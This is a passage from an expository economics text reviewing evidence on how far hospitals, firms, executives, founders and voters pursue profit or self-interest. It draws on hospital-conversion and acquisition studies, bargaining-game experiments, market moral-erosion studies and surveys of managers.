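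The instrument is also imperfect because one of the three hurdles, the requirement for official permission to invest, applies to all hospitals, including those that never consider converting. It could therefore affect the number of surgical beds directly, rather than only through conversion. The researchers found that each hurdle separately made conversion less likely and that the laws did not change how concentrated local markets were, but neither result rules out a direct effect.

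Even if conversion does cause the cuts, the earlier services may not have come from a sense of mission. American tax authorities expect a non-profit hospital to run an emergency room open to everyone and to treat Medicaid patients as a condition of its tax exemption. If the exemption saves a hospital $4 million a year and its emergency room loses $3 million, a manager who cared only about money would keep the emergency room open. After conversion the hospital has no exemption to protect, so the same manager would close the emergency room. The study favours this explanation. Horwitz and Nichols suspect that state laws on non-profit status matter more than tax law, but in either case the hospital might be obeying a rule rather than acting from a sense of mission.

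### Dialysis clinics and nursing homes

A change of owner can alter an organisation's behaviour even if it was already run for profit. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 1,200 independent American dialysis clinics that large chains bought between 1998 and 2010. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. About two-thirds of the clinics were already for-profit.

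Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most dialysis patients, paid a fixed amount for each dialysis session but paid separately for every unit of certain drugs, the most important of which was Epogen, a treatment for anaemia. After a chain bought a clinic, the average dose of Epogen rose by 129%. Clinics also switched between two equally effective iron drugs, and the chains preferred the one that came in 100 mg vials to the one that came in 62.5 mg vials. Medicare paid for the whole vial even if staff threw most of it away, so a clinic that opened four vials could bill for 400 mg of the chains' preferred drug but only 250 mg of the other.

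The clinics also replaced nurses with cheaper technicians, and each employee looked after 11.7% more patients. Patients became 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in a given month. New patients were 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list within a year, and the share who survived their first year fell by 1.3 percentage points, from a sample average of about 75%. Some results improved, as clinics more often removed enough waste from patients' blood and fewer patients had severe anaemia. But more patients had blood counts above the recommended limit, which raises the risk of heart problems, and Medicare paid 6.9% more per session.

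Eliason and colleagues compared changes at each clinic after its purchase with changes over the same period at clinics that kept the same owner. Epogen doses rose only after the purchase and levelled off about six months later. New patients were slightly healthier after the purchase, so sicker patients do not explain the worse outcomes. Most findings also held when the researchers compared the same patients before and after the purchase.

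This evidence is more about chains than about legal form. Chains bought Epogen at a discount, so an independent owner who wanted profit just as much would have had less reason to raise the doses. According to Eliason and colleagues, an independent clinic that copied the chains' doses would have earned only 55% as much from them. There was limited evidence that non-profit clinics changed more than for-profit ones after a purchase. Competition did not restrain the chains, since patients seldom switch clinics. The effects were similar where the purchased clinic was the only one in the area.

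In 2021 Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues reported a similar pattern in nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them within a few years. Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so this too compares degrees of commercial pressure. Sicker patients might choose different homes from healthier ones, but people tend to choose a home nearby. The researchers therefore compared otherwise similar patients whose chance of going to a private-equity home differed because of how close they lived to one relative to other homes. Going to a private-equity home raised a short-stay Medicare patient's chance of dying within 90 days by about 10%, and public spending per stay by 11%. The homes employed fewer nursing staff and spent more on rent, interest and fees to their owners.

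Patients who live near a nursing home owned by a private-equity firm might differ from other patients in ways the researchers could not observe. But the researchers also compared each home before and after it changed hands, so a buyer's preference for homes that had always been bad cannot explain the result.

### Why non-profits can respond to money and still differ

Duggan found non-profits just as responsive to money as for-profits, while Horwitz and Nichols found them somewhat less responsive in both urban and rural areas. The size of the payments may explain much of this difference. Suppose a for-profit hospital closes any service that loses money, while a non-profit hospital tolerates a loss of up to $2 million a year on psychiatric care. If lower payments turn a $1 million profit on that care into a $1 million loss, only the for-profit closes the service, but if the loss is $5 million,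 both close it. A researcher who saw only the second case would wrongly conclude that the two hospitals had the same aims.

The Californian payments were large, and they rewarded hospitals for treating Medi-Cal patients, which a charitable hospital should have been willing to do anyway. A non-profit manager could have sought these patients to help the poor, to pay for other services or to build up reserves, and the behaviour would have looked the same as seeking profit. Psychiatric emergency care comes closer to a case where profit conflicts with other aims, because a hospital loses money by providing it. Whether a hospital offers it is better evidence of a difference in aims, except where the law requires the service.

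Duggan's results imply that a private non-profit should change little when it becomes for-profit and that a government hospital should change a lot, but the conversion study found effects at least as large among private non-profits as among government hospitals. Tax rules could explain this, since they would make even a non-profit motivated by money keep services that it would drop after converting. A real but limited commitment to the community could also explain it, and hospitals' responses to a generous payment for Medi-Cal patients would not have revealed that commitment.

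A non-profit's tolerance for losses also depends on how much money it has. After the stock market collapse of 2008, non-profit hospitals cut relatively unprofitable services that mainly helped poor patients, according to Horwitz and Nichols, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. Predicting that those hospitals would behave like for-profits would have been more accurate in 2009 than in 2007, even if their managers' goals had not changed.

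## Controlled experiments on individuals, groups and firms

Researchers who compare hospitals must separate the effects of the owners' aims from those of tax rules, location or lack of money. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and randomly assigns people to different rules. If the groups then behave differently, the cause is either the rules or chance.

### Dividing a sum of money

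In the *dictator game*, one person receives some money, say £10, and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger. Someone who wants only money gives nothing. In the *ultimatum game*, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A stranger who wants only money accepts any positive amount. If the first person expects this and also wants only money, they offer as little as possible.

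In ultimatum games in rich countries, proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. In dictator games, dictators give a little over a quarter of the money on average, and roughly a third of them give nothing.

The proposers may still be selfish. Suppose responders accept £1 30% of the time, £2 half the time, £3 75% of the time, £4 95% of the time and £5 always. A proposer with £10 can then expect to keep £2.70, £4.00, £5.25, £5.70 or £5.00 respectively, so the most profitable offer is £4. The responders contradict the selfish model, because they give up £2 to punish a stranger. A forecaster who assumed that everyone was selfish would get the proposers wrong too, since even a selfish proposer has to plan for responders who care about fairness.

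In the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families mostly farm and forage on their own, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a full crew to catch anything. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer, as selfish players would, but proposers still offered more than they needed. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. The selfish model did not fully describe behaviour in any of the 15 societies. People made higher offers in societies that traded more in markets. Henrich and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2010, but neither study can show that trade made people fairer.

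Gifts in the dictator game are a poor guide to how much people care about strangers in general. John List reported in 2007 that about 70% of dictators gave something in the usual game, but only about a third did when they could also take a dollar from the other person. Many dictators were probably avoiding the meanest choice available, so a forecaster cannot use their gifts to calculate how much profit the same people would give up at work.

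### Groups

Boards and cabinets make decisions as groups. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and concluded that groups are more likely to do what standard game theory predicts.

In 1998, Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv compared groups with individuals in a single round of the ultimatum game. In some games, one person made an offer to another. In others, three people agreed on an offer, and another three agreed on whether to accept it. The groups demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. If individuals would offer £4.50 out of £10, for example, a group would offer about £3.50. Groups also seemed to accept smaller offers, but there were too few cases to be sure, according to Charness and Sutter's *Suggested further reading*, a list of studies that accompanies the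 review.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer's offer depends partly on what they expect the other side to accept. The dictator game is a cleaner test of selfishness because the other side can't refuse. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals. The most selfish member had the most influence on what the group gave. Some of the effect persisted when members later decided alone, as those from groups that gave little also gave less on their own.

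Groups are also better than individuals at some kinds of reasoning. In one test, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Charness and two colleagues found that 58% of individuals and 26% of groups of three got this wrong. In another game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly logical players who expect the same of each other all choose 0. Kocher and Sutter found that groups started with similar numbers to individuals but moved towards 0 faster in later rounds.

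Groups are not more consistent than individuals in every kind of choice, however. Two studies on Charness and Sutter's list looked for violations of the standard rules of rational choice between gambles, and neither found a systematic difference between groups and individuals. Groups of five bidding for an object of uncertain value were no better than individuals at avoiding bids that were too high. But pairs of traders produced smaller price bubbles than individuals in an experimental asset market. Groups probably do best when one member can see the right answer and prove it to the others, which is possible in the Linda problem but not when deciding how much risk a company should take.

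The finding on selfishness has exceptions too. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui found in 1997 that pairs gave about as much as individuals in the dictator game, and that the more generous member had more influence. In the *gift-exchange game*, an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to make. Kocher and Sutter found that groups who discussed their decisions by electronic chat paid lower wages and made less effort than individuals. Groups who talked face to face paid about the same wages as individuals and made more effort. A board that meets in person may therefore be less selfish than the chat experiments suggest.

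Discussion may not be the main reason groups behave differently from individuals. In an investment experiment, Sutter (2009) found that individuals who decided on behalf of a group invested about as much as groups did, and more than people who decided only for themselves. A company director is in a similar position, because being generous means spending other people's money.

Unlike the ferry board whose votes formed a cycle, the groups in these experiments also had little to disagree about, because their members usually all gained from the same sum of money.

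### Markets and motives

Competition can make fair-minded people produce the outcome that the selfish model predicts. In a version of the ultimatum game that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, several proposers competed to make the best offer to one responder, and the proposers kept almost nothing. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reviews later experiments of this kind with the same result. A proposer who offers half because they think it is fair loses to someone who offers 60%, so their sense of fairness affects only whether they get the deal.

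In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that had no aims. Each program bought or sold in an auction, drawing its bids or asking prices at random. The only restriction was a budget rule that stopped buyers from bidding more than an item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. These programs achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, roughly as much as human traders in the same markets. Random traders without the budget rule did worse.

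Suppose, for example, that two buyers value an item at 100 and 60, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 20, 50 and 70. The total gain is largest, at 90, when the two cheaper sellers sell. The budget rule prevents any trade in which the item costs more than it is worth to the buyer, so the main risk is that the most expensive seller displaces a cheaper one. This seldom happens. If buyers bid at random between 0 and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 200, the bid of the buyer who values the item at 100 will reach the cheapest seller's asking price in 18% of random pairs, but the most expensive seller's in only 3.5%. Even if the most expensive seller displaces the middle one, the total gain is still 70.

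Like Becker's random buyer, these traders show that the rules of a market can produce a result that economists usually attribute to rational choice. An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that the companies in it are maximisers. The result applies to the market as a whole, and individual random traders' profits were further from the theoretical prediction than people's were. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that random traders' prices approach the competitive price only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes.

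### "Someone else would do it"

Markets might also weaken people's moral restraint. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a laboratory mouse be gassed. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this version, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

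Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that in the earlier experiment people who decided alone made one decision, while those in the market had ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment in which taking the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery, and separately varied whether people decided in a market and how many rounds they had. The table gives the share of people willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less, counting anyone in the ten-round versions who was willing at least once.

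| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition did. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who gives in to a temptation 10% of the time has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. But repetition still had a smaller effect when Bartling and colleagues classified people by their typical round instead of their least moral one. About 60% of people who made the decision alone ten times changed their minimum price at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a generous choice in one round licensed a selfish one in another.

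A company that faces the same temptation every quarter may be much more likely to break its principle eventually than in any one quarter. Knowing a principle also doesn't ensure that people follow it. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most participants would judge taking 20 francs instead of funding the surgery, and 61 said most would consider it inappropriate. Yet in the one-round experiment, more than half of participants were willing to take some amount up to 20 francs.

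In these markets, a trader who refused could still stop a deal. In real markets, traders can often excuse a deal by saying that someone else would make it if they didn't. Ziegler and colleagues note that Tony Blair and Boris Johnson both used this excuse to defend British arms sales. Some AI developers use it to justify building models they consider dangerous. Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in markets with five buyers and five sellers, where each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The first trades were worth several euros to the traders, but the last gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share.

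Each person could trade one unit in the first version and three in the second, and in both, anyone who refused to trade reduced total trade. In the third, any one person could supply or buy all 15 units, so refusing was unlikely to save a donation. The share of people who tried to make the €0.20 trades was 16% in the first version, 32% in the second and 83% in the third. Total trade in the third version was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish traders would have produced.

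Most people traded, so a few unscrupulous people were not the main cause of that total, though they could have produced it by themselves because nothing limited how much they traded. Ziegler and colleagues also formed markets entirely from people whose earlier choices were close to average, and the result was the same. In a further test, they told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others about one in which few had. Those who expected more competitors to be active traded more themselves. People rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three kinds of market, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was right.

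In other experiments, the excuse had less effect. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), people did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do it instead. Bartling (2015), in *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, interpreted this to mean that people seem to care about their own conduct where the norm is clear and about the final outcome where it isn't. The published version of *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports only that the data are consistent with a norm limiting the excuse.

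This is hard to reconcile with the traders who cancelled vaccine donations despite recognising a norm against it. Perhaps traders in Ziegler and colleagues' markets found it increasingly hard to hold back as they watched others take the money unit by unit. If so, written principles will restrain a company less once it sees its rivals profit from breaking them.

The excuse also seems weaker when people only read about it. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose, for example, between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more. The journeys were hypothetical, but some participants received either the €25 or a donation to cut carbon emissions, depending on their choice. Telling people that someone else might take their seat on the plane raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points, and telling them that the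 seat might go to waste raised it by 12.1 points. A similar "someone else" statement had no clear effect on whether they bought apples from New Zealand. In the later analysis, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), the "someone else" excuse did not raise selfish choices significantly more than neutral facts about the products did.

Holzmann also ran an experiment in which another buyer could actually replace the first. One participant could buy up to two products that caused emissions, and in some markets a second participant could then buy whatever was left. Total purchases rose when there was a second buyer, mostly because second buyers took what first buyers had left, rather than because first buyers bought more on the excuse that someone else would. One person's restraint can therefore have little effect on the total, even when the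 excuse has little effect on anyone's conscience. Someone forecasting how much an industry will pollute can often ignore its most principled company, but would need to consider that company's principles to forecast what it will do.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on their design. In *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed their own test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, with 18,123 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations in the standardised analysis. With an effect of that size, a random person facing competition would behave less morally than a random person not facing it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.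 If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment with mice or vaccines therefore cannot establish what competition does in general.

### Students, boards and cabinets

Most participants in laboratory experiments are students playing for small sums. Higher stakes can make people behave more as the selfish model predicts. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India for sums worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of work, and found that rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. Rejecting a 20% offer costs £2 when the total is £10 but £2,000 when it is £10,000, and few people will give up that much to punish a stranger.

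Experience does not always push behaviour in the same direction. In a 2014 study by Brad LeVeck and colleagues, 102 American policy and business leaders, averaging 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, were more likely than students and the general public to reject low offers, and the most experienced leaders demanded the most. Ernst Fehr and John List found in 2004 that chief executives in Costa Rica were both more trusting of strangers and more trustworthy than students. Students may therefore be more selfish than the people they stand in for, at least when the stakes are modest.

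A leader who rejects a low offer might also be protecting a reputation out of habit. Doing so gains nothing in a single game with a stranger, but a government that gives way may face a tougher demand later. Researchers exclude future dealings to measure fairness by itself, which makes the motive easier to identify but the behaviour less like a cabinet's.

Boards and cabinets also differ from laboratory groups in how they form and work. A group of three students meets for an hour and has no chair, lawyers or minutes. Directors and ministers have spent years competing for their posts, depend on staff for their information, and may have to explain their decision to shareholders or voters. In one study that Charness and Sutter list, people who might have to justify their decisions face to face became less averse to losses, and so closer to standard theory. A forecaster can reasonably conclude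 from laboratory experiments that discussion, or a rival who would step in, can change what people do, but the experiments cannot show how large the effect would be for a particular board.

### Trials with firms

Some researchers have avoided these problems by running experiments on working companies. In the best-known trial, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues provided free management consulting at 20 plants belonging to 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at 14 of them helping managers introduce practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking stock.

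Productivity at these 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other six, which Bloom and colleagues estimated was worth roughly $300,000 a year per plant. The sample was small, but the researchers chose at random which firms got the full treatment, and the gains were too large for the profits the firms had been forgoing to count as second-order losses. Many owners had never heard of some of the practices and doubted that other practices would be profitable. They could have wanted profit as much as economic theory assumes and still have missed these gains for years.

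Competition had not driven these firms out of business, partly because tariffs protected them from imports. Well-run rivals also had trouble expanding because owners trusted only relatives with senior posts. As a result, the number of male family members predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. When the researchers returned about nine years after the trial began, the plants had dropped roughly half the practices they had adopted, though they were still better managed than the others.

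Many firms fail to accept a lower fee, even though this takes no effort to learn, unlike new management practices. *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?* (Gertler, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a payments company in Mexico that offered 33,978 firms a lower charge for processing their customers' payments. A reminder increased the number that accepted by 15%, and announcing the reminder in advance increased it by another 7%. For example, if 200 of 1,000 firms would have accepted without a reminder, about 230 would accept with one, and about 246 if they had been told to expect it.

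The reminder did not make the offer more valuable, so some managers had probably forgotten about it. The advance notice seems to have worked by building trust, as surveys indicated that firms trusted the offer more once the payments company had sent the reminder as promised. Managers who receive many fraudulent messages can sensibly ignore an unexpected offer of free money, so some refusals may have been caution instead of neglect. A deadline increased acceptance by 8% among smaller firms but had no effect on larger ones.

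Firms may also miss profits because they misjudge the future. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 American firms to predict how much they would sell through a large payments company over the next three months. Most firms could win a cash-like reward if their forecast was within 10% of the sales the company recorded. Only 18% of the 18,060 forecasts were that accurate, though in one round firms put their chance of this at 63% on average. Firms overestimated their sales by 16% on average, and their forecasts would have been slightly more accurate if they had repeated the previous quarter's sales.

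Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomised trials to find out why:

| What firms received | Effect on the share of accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| A request to look up their recent sales first | Up 2 percentage points, from 17.2% |
| A larger reward for accuracy | Up 0.9 points for each extra $100, from 16.1% |
| Practice at forecasting for an imaginary business | No measurable effect |
| A prompt to think through good and bad scenarios | No measurable effect |

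None of these improvements lasted into later rounds. Looking up the sales figures took so little time that it earned firms the equivalent of about $300 an hour in extra rewards, but those who had looked them up once forecast no better the next time.

A $400 reward removed about three-quarters of the average optimism in owners' forecasts, which suggests that owners can be more realistic when it pays. They may usually prefer to be optimistic because it helps them motivate themselves, their staff or their investors. But average optimism accounted for only about 3% of the squared forecast error. Most of the rest came from persistent optimism or pessimism at particular firms and from errors that varied from one forecast to the next, and larger rewards did little to reduce either.

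These errors probably affect decisions as well as survey answers. Firms that had been too optimistic went on to employ more people than similar firms, which is consistent with hiring for demand that never came. Even if every owner wanted profit, a forecaster who assumed so could predict too few staff, because the owners would be maximising profit for a future they had misjudged.

The median firm in Bloom and colleagues' sample had two employees, and the founder usually made the forecast. Larger firms in the sample made more accurate forecasts but were no less optimistic on average. In a separate survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of those with fewer than ten.

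## Surveys of managers, founders and voters

Experiments show how people behave under rules a researcher has chosen. To find out how managers make decisions at work, economists have often asked them, and have argued since the 1930s about how useful the answers are as evidence.

### Adding a margin to cost

In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch published the results of interviews with 38 British businessmen about how they set prices. To maximise profit, a business needs to know roughly how many customers a higher price would drive away. Many of the businessmen had apparently never tried to estimate this. They said they worked out the average cost of a product, including its share of overheads such as rent, and added a margin for profit, a method Hall and Hitch called *full-cost pricing*.

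Suppose a factory spends £6 on materials and labour for each lamp and £4,000 a week on rent, and normally makes 1,000 lamps a week. The full cost of a lamp is £10, and a 10% margin brings the price to £11. If the rent rises by £1,000 a week, adding the same margin to the new full cost of £11 gives a price of £12.10. A profit maximiser would leave the price unchanged, because the factory owes the same rent however many lamps it sells.

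The original price of £11 may still have been the most profitable, as it would be if a 1% price rise cut the factory's sales by 2.2%. Heflebower (1955) pointed out in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* that firms choose their margins partly by learning what works against their rivals, so the rule can reflect demand even if the manager never thinks about demand.

Heflebower also thought the evidence for full-cost pricing was thin. Hall and Hitch had not chosen their businessmen at random, and many of the 38 admitted that they did not follow the rule, or followed it only when demand was good. General Motors calculated a full-cost price for its cars but usually charged less. Surveys often supported the theory, while detailed studies of single industries mostly did not. Heflebower was troubled that researchers had accepted businessmen's answers without checking them against what the businessmen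 did.

In 1946 the dispute spread to wages. Richard Lester argued from questionnaires that employers hardly change the size of their workforce when wages change, and Machlup defended the standard theory. Twenty years later Machlup called the result a draw, because textbooks still taught the profit-maximising firm but journals kept publishing alternatives to it.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, compared asking businessmen about their decisions to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. An 85-year-old who credits a nightly whisky is probably wrong, but can say reliably whether they smoke, and a researcher can check. Similarly, managers may know what rule they follow without knowing whether it is why their firm survives.

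Altomonte (2015) provides a check of this kind. In a survey of more than 14,000 European firms, about 75% of those that set their own prices said they added a margin to total cost. American data also showed that prices follow the cost of variable inputs, such as materials, less closely in industries where fixed costs probably matter more. Full-cost pricing would have this effect. If the lamp factory's materials and labour cost 10% more, its full cost and its price rise by only 6%. The data fit what the managers said, though industries with high fixed costs may differ in other ways, such as how much competition they face.

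### Executives who would give up value

Public companies report their earnings every quarter, and investors compare them with the previous year's and with analysts' forecasts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 senior financial executives, mostly at public companies. Of these, 78% said they would sacrifice at least a little long-term value to make earnings smoother. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal 2006), a later account of the survey, reports that 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if this lost some value.

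The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose investors required 12%. A $100 million project on those terms that paid out after a year would be worth about $3.6 million more than it cost. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. A company maximising long-term value would accept the project even if it then missed the analysts' forecast. The executives put the chance of accepting it at 80% if earnings would still reach $1.90, but only 59% if they would fall to $1.80.

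About 77% of executives agreed that meeting targets helped management's reputation, while only 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The executives believed that investors overreact to a missed target, so giving up a little value to meet it does less harm than missing it. They therefore mostly disagreed that this was an agency problem, although their answers sound like managers protecting their careers at the owners' expense.

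Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. Their answers were unflattering, though, which makes them easier to believe. The executives' claim that they seldom used accounting adjustments to reach a target is less credible, because the survey took place in 2003, soon after the accounting fraud at Enron. Graham and colleagues acknowledged that executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

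Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for the same behaviour in the records of about 1,500 American public companies between 1990 and 2018. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met analysts' forecasts than at those that just missed them. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, because companies must subtract research spending from profit immediately but can spread the cost of equipment over several years, so cutting equipment spending does little for this year's profit. The executives' fears were also reasonable, since top managers who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it and were less likely to leave the company in the following year.

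In Terry's model, this pressure to meet targets raises the value of the average firm by about 1%, even though some of the resulting cuts are wasteful. Without it, managers would spend too much on research because they enjoy running large programmes. The estimate depends on managers really having this taste for research. If they do, the executives may have been right that particular cuts lost value, and owners who want profit may still have good reason to keep the targets.

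### Rules of thumb and discount rates

Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, compares more recent surveys of finance chiefs with those of two decades earlier. The newer surveys suggest that companies use simple rules and rarely change them. Many companies, especially small ones, still choose projects by *payback*, how soon a project returns the money spent on it. By this rule, a £100,000 machine that brings in £50,000 a year for two years is better than one that brings in £30,000 a year for ten, although the first makes no profit. Finance chiefs trust their own plans only about two years ahead, which may be one reason they like quick returns. One executive called a full analysis "a luxury that is not available". Graham thinks Simon's satisficing fits much of this behaviour.

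Graham also found that finance chiefs now describe a more even balance between shareholders and other groups, such as employees, but left open whether this change is genuine. Answers about aims are harder to check than answers about rules, and people asked about their aims have more reason to please the listener.

Researchers can check the discount rates that companies use. A company usually approves a project only if the expected return exceeds a minimum, which managers call a discount rate or hurdle rate. In standard theory this rate should equal the *cost of capital*, the return that the company's lenders and shareholders require. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors and analysts between 2002 and 2021, at about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. Managers have some incentive to be truthful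 on these calls, since analysts can compare the figures with later results and lawyers can use them as evidence.

The discount rates that firms state predict their investment. When the gap between a firm's discount rate and its own estimate of its cost of capital grew by 1 percentage point, its investment rate fell by 0.9 points over the next year. This is about what a standard model implies for a firm that uses the rate it states.

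However, firms adjust these rates slowly. When a firm's estimate of its cost of capital rises by 1 percentage point, its discount rate does not change on average within two years, and rises by 0.25 points after three or four years and about 0.7 after seven to eleven. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, add that most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so they know about the change but choose not to act on it.

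Suppose a firm's cost of capital falls from 9% to 7% while its discount rate stays at 12%. A forecaster who assumed that the firm maximised its value would expect it to start accepting projects that return 8%, but the firm would keep rejecting them, as a forecaster who had heard it state its discount rate on a conference call would predict.

A high discount rate can be reasonable. Many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the rate to compensate. Managers also argue that a stable rate reassures investors that the firm will not expand just to get bigger. But since 2002 the gap between discount rates and the cost of capital has grown mainly at firms with a lot of market power, which suggests that firms facing more competition could not sustain a wider one. Other surveys of finance chiefs show no such growth, with both averages almost the same in 2019 as in 2003.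 Gormsen and Huber measured changes within the same firms, so their result is less likely to reflect a change in which firms took part.

### Founders who keep control

Founders often have to choose between wealth and power. A start-up can usually attract more money and talent if its founder gives investors control of the board or lets an experienced chief executive take over. Noam Wasserman, who has surveyed thousands of founders, describes this as a choice between being rich and being king.

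In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman used data on 6,130 American start-ups to estimate how much less companies were worth when their founders kept control. A founder could keep control of the board, the job of chief executive, or both, and the company was worth 17.1–22.0% less for each one kept. If the effects compound, a company worth $20 million with a founder who had kept neither would be worth $12–14 million with a founder who had kept both.

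The founder may lose less than the company, since half of a $13 million company is worth more than a quarter of a $20 million one. But in a 2008 article Wasserman reported that founders who gave up more of their shares to attract partners, staff and investors tended to end up with more valuable stakes as well.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. Investors may take over the most promising companies and leave founders in charge of the rest, in which case founder control would be associated with low value without causing it. Many founders also have no choice about giving up control. In a sample of 212 start-ups, Wasserman found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and that four out of five founders were forced out of the job.

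Founders seem to value control, since so many had to be forced out, though not necessarily for its own sake. Some may think they are the best person to make the company valuable, and others may want to protect its mission from investors. Still, a forecaster who assumed that founders wanted only money would expect more of them to step aside willingly. A founder's early decisions, such as whether to accept an investor who demands a board seat, probably predict later ones better than any general assumption about founders.

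### What voters want

The psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of American opinion research in the early 1990s and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on people's political views. They defined self-interest as a policy's effect on the material well-being of a person and their family in the fairly near future. Unemployed people were only slightly keener than others on government job programmes, and people without health insurance were hardly more likely to support national health insurance. Party loyalty, ideology and racial attitudes predicted opinions much better. The main exceptions were policies with large and obvious personal effects. Californian homeowners, for example, were especially likely to support the property tax cut of 1978, and smokers to oppose cigarette taxes.

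Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban challenged this conclusion in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014). One of their objections was that researchers had adjusted for party and ideology, which may themselves result from self-interest. Suppose 70 of 100 poor voters and 30 of 100 rich ones join a party that wants higher taxes on the rich, and everyone in that party supports the tax and nobody else does. Support is 70% among the poor and 30% among the rich. But within each party, rich and poor agree completely, so a researcher who adjusts for party will find that income has no effect.

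Their other objection was that Sears and Funk's definition was too narrow. People have interests in sexual freedom, status and protection from discrimination, as well as in money. On this view, atheists who oppose prayer in schools and people with casual sex lives who support abortion rights are pursuing their own interests.

The first objection is a good one, but many people inherit their party from their parents, and adjusting for party is reasonable in that case. The second risks making the theory untestable, unless Weeden and Kurzban say in advance which groups should hold which views. Values may also shape how people live, rather than the reverse.

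Even if Sears and Funk are right about voters, their conclusion may not apply to managers or ministers. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose practically nothing by ignoring their own interests, whereas a finance chief might lose their job for ignoring an earnings target.

### Overestimating selfishness

People also tend to overestimate how selfish others are. In a 1998 paper, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing. Of the students, 73% said they would do it for the money and 63% said they would do it for free. When students guessed how their peers would answer, they guessed 62% and 33% on average. They expected payment to nearly double the number of donors, but it raised the number who agreed by about a sixth. In other studies, Miller and Ratner found that people also overestimated how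 much belonging to a group affected opinions on policies that would help or harm it.

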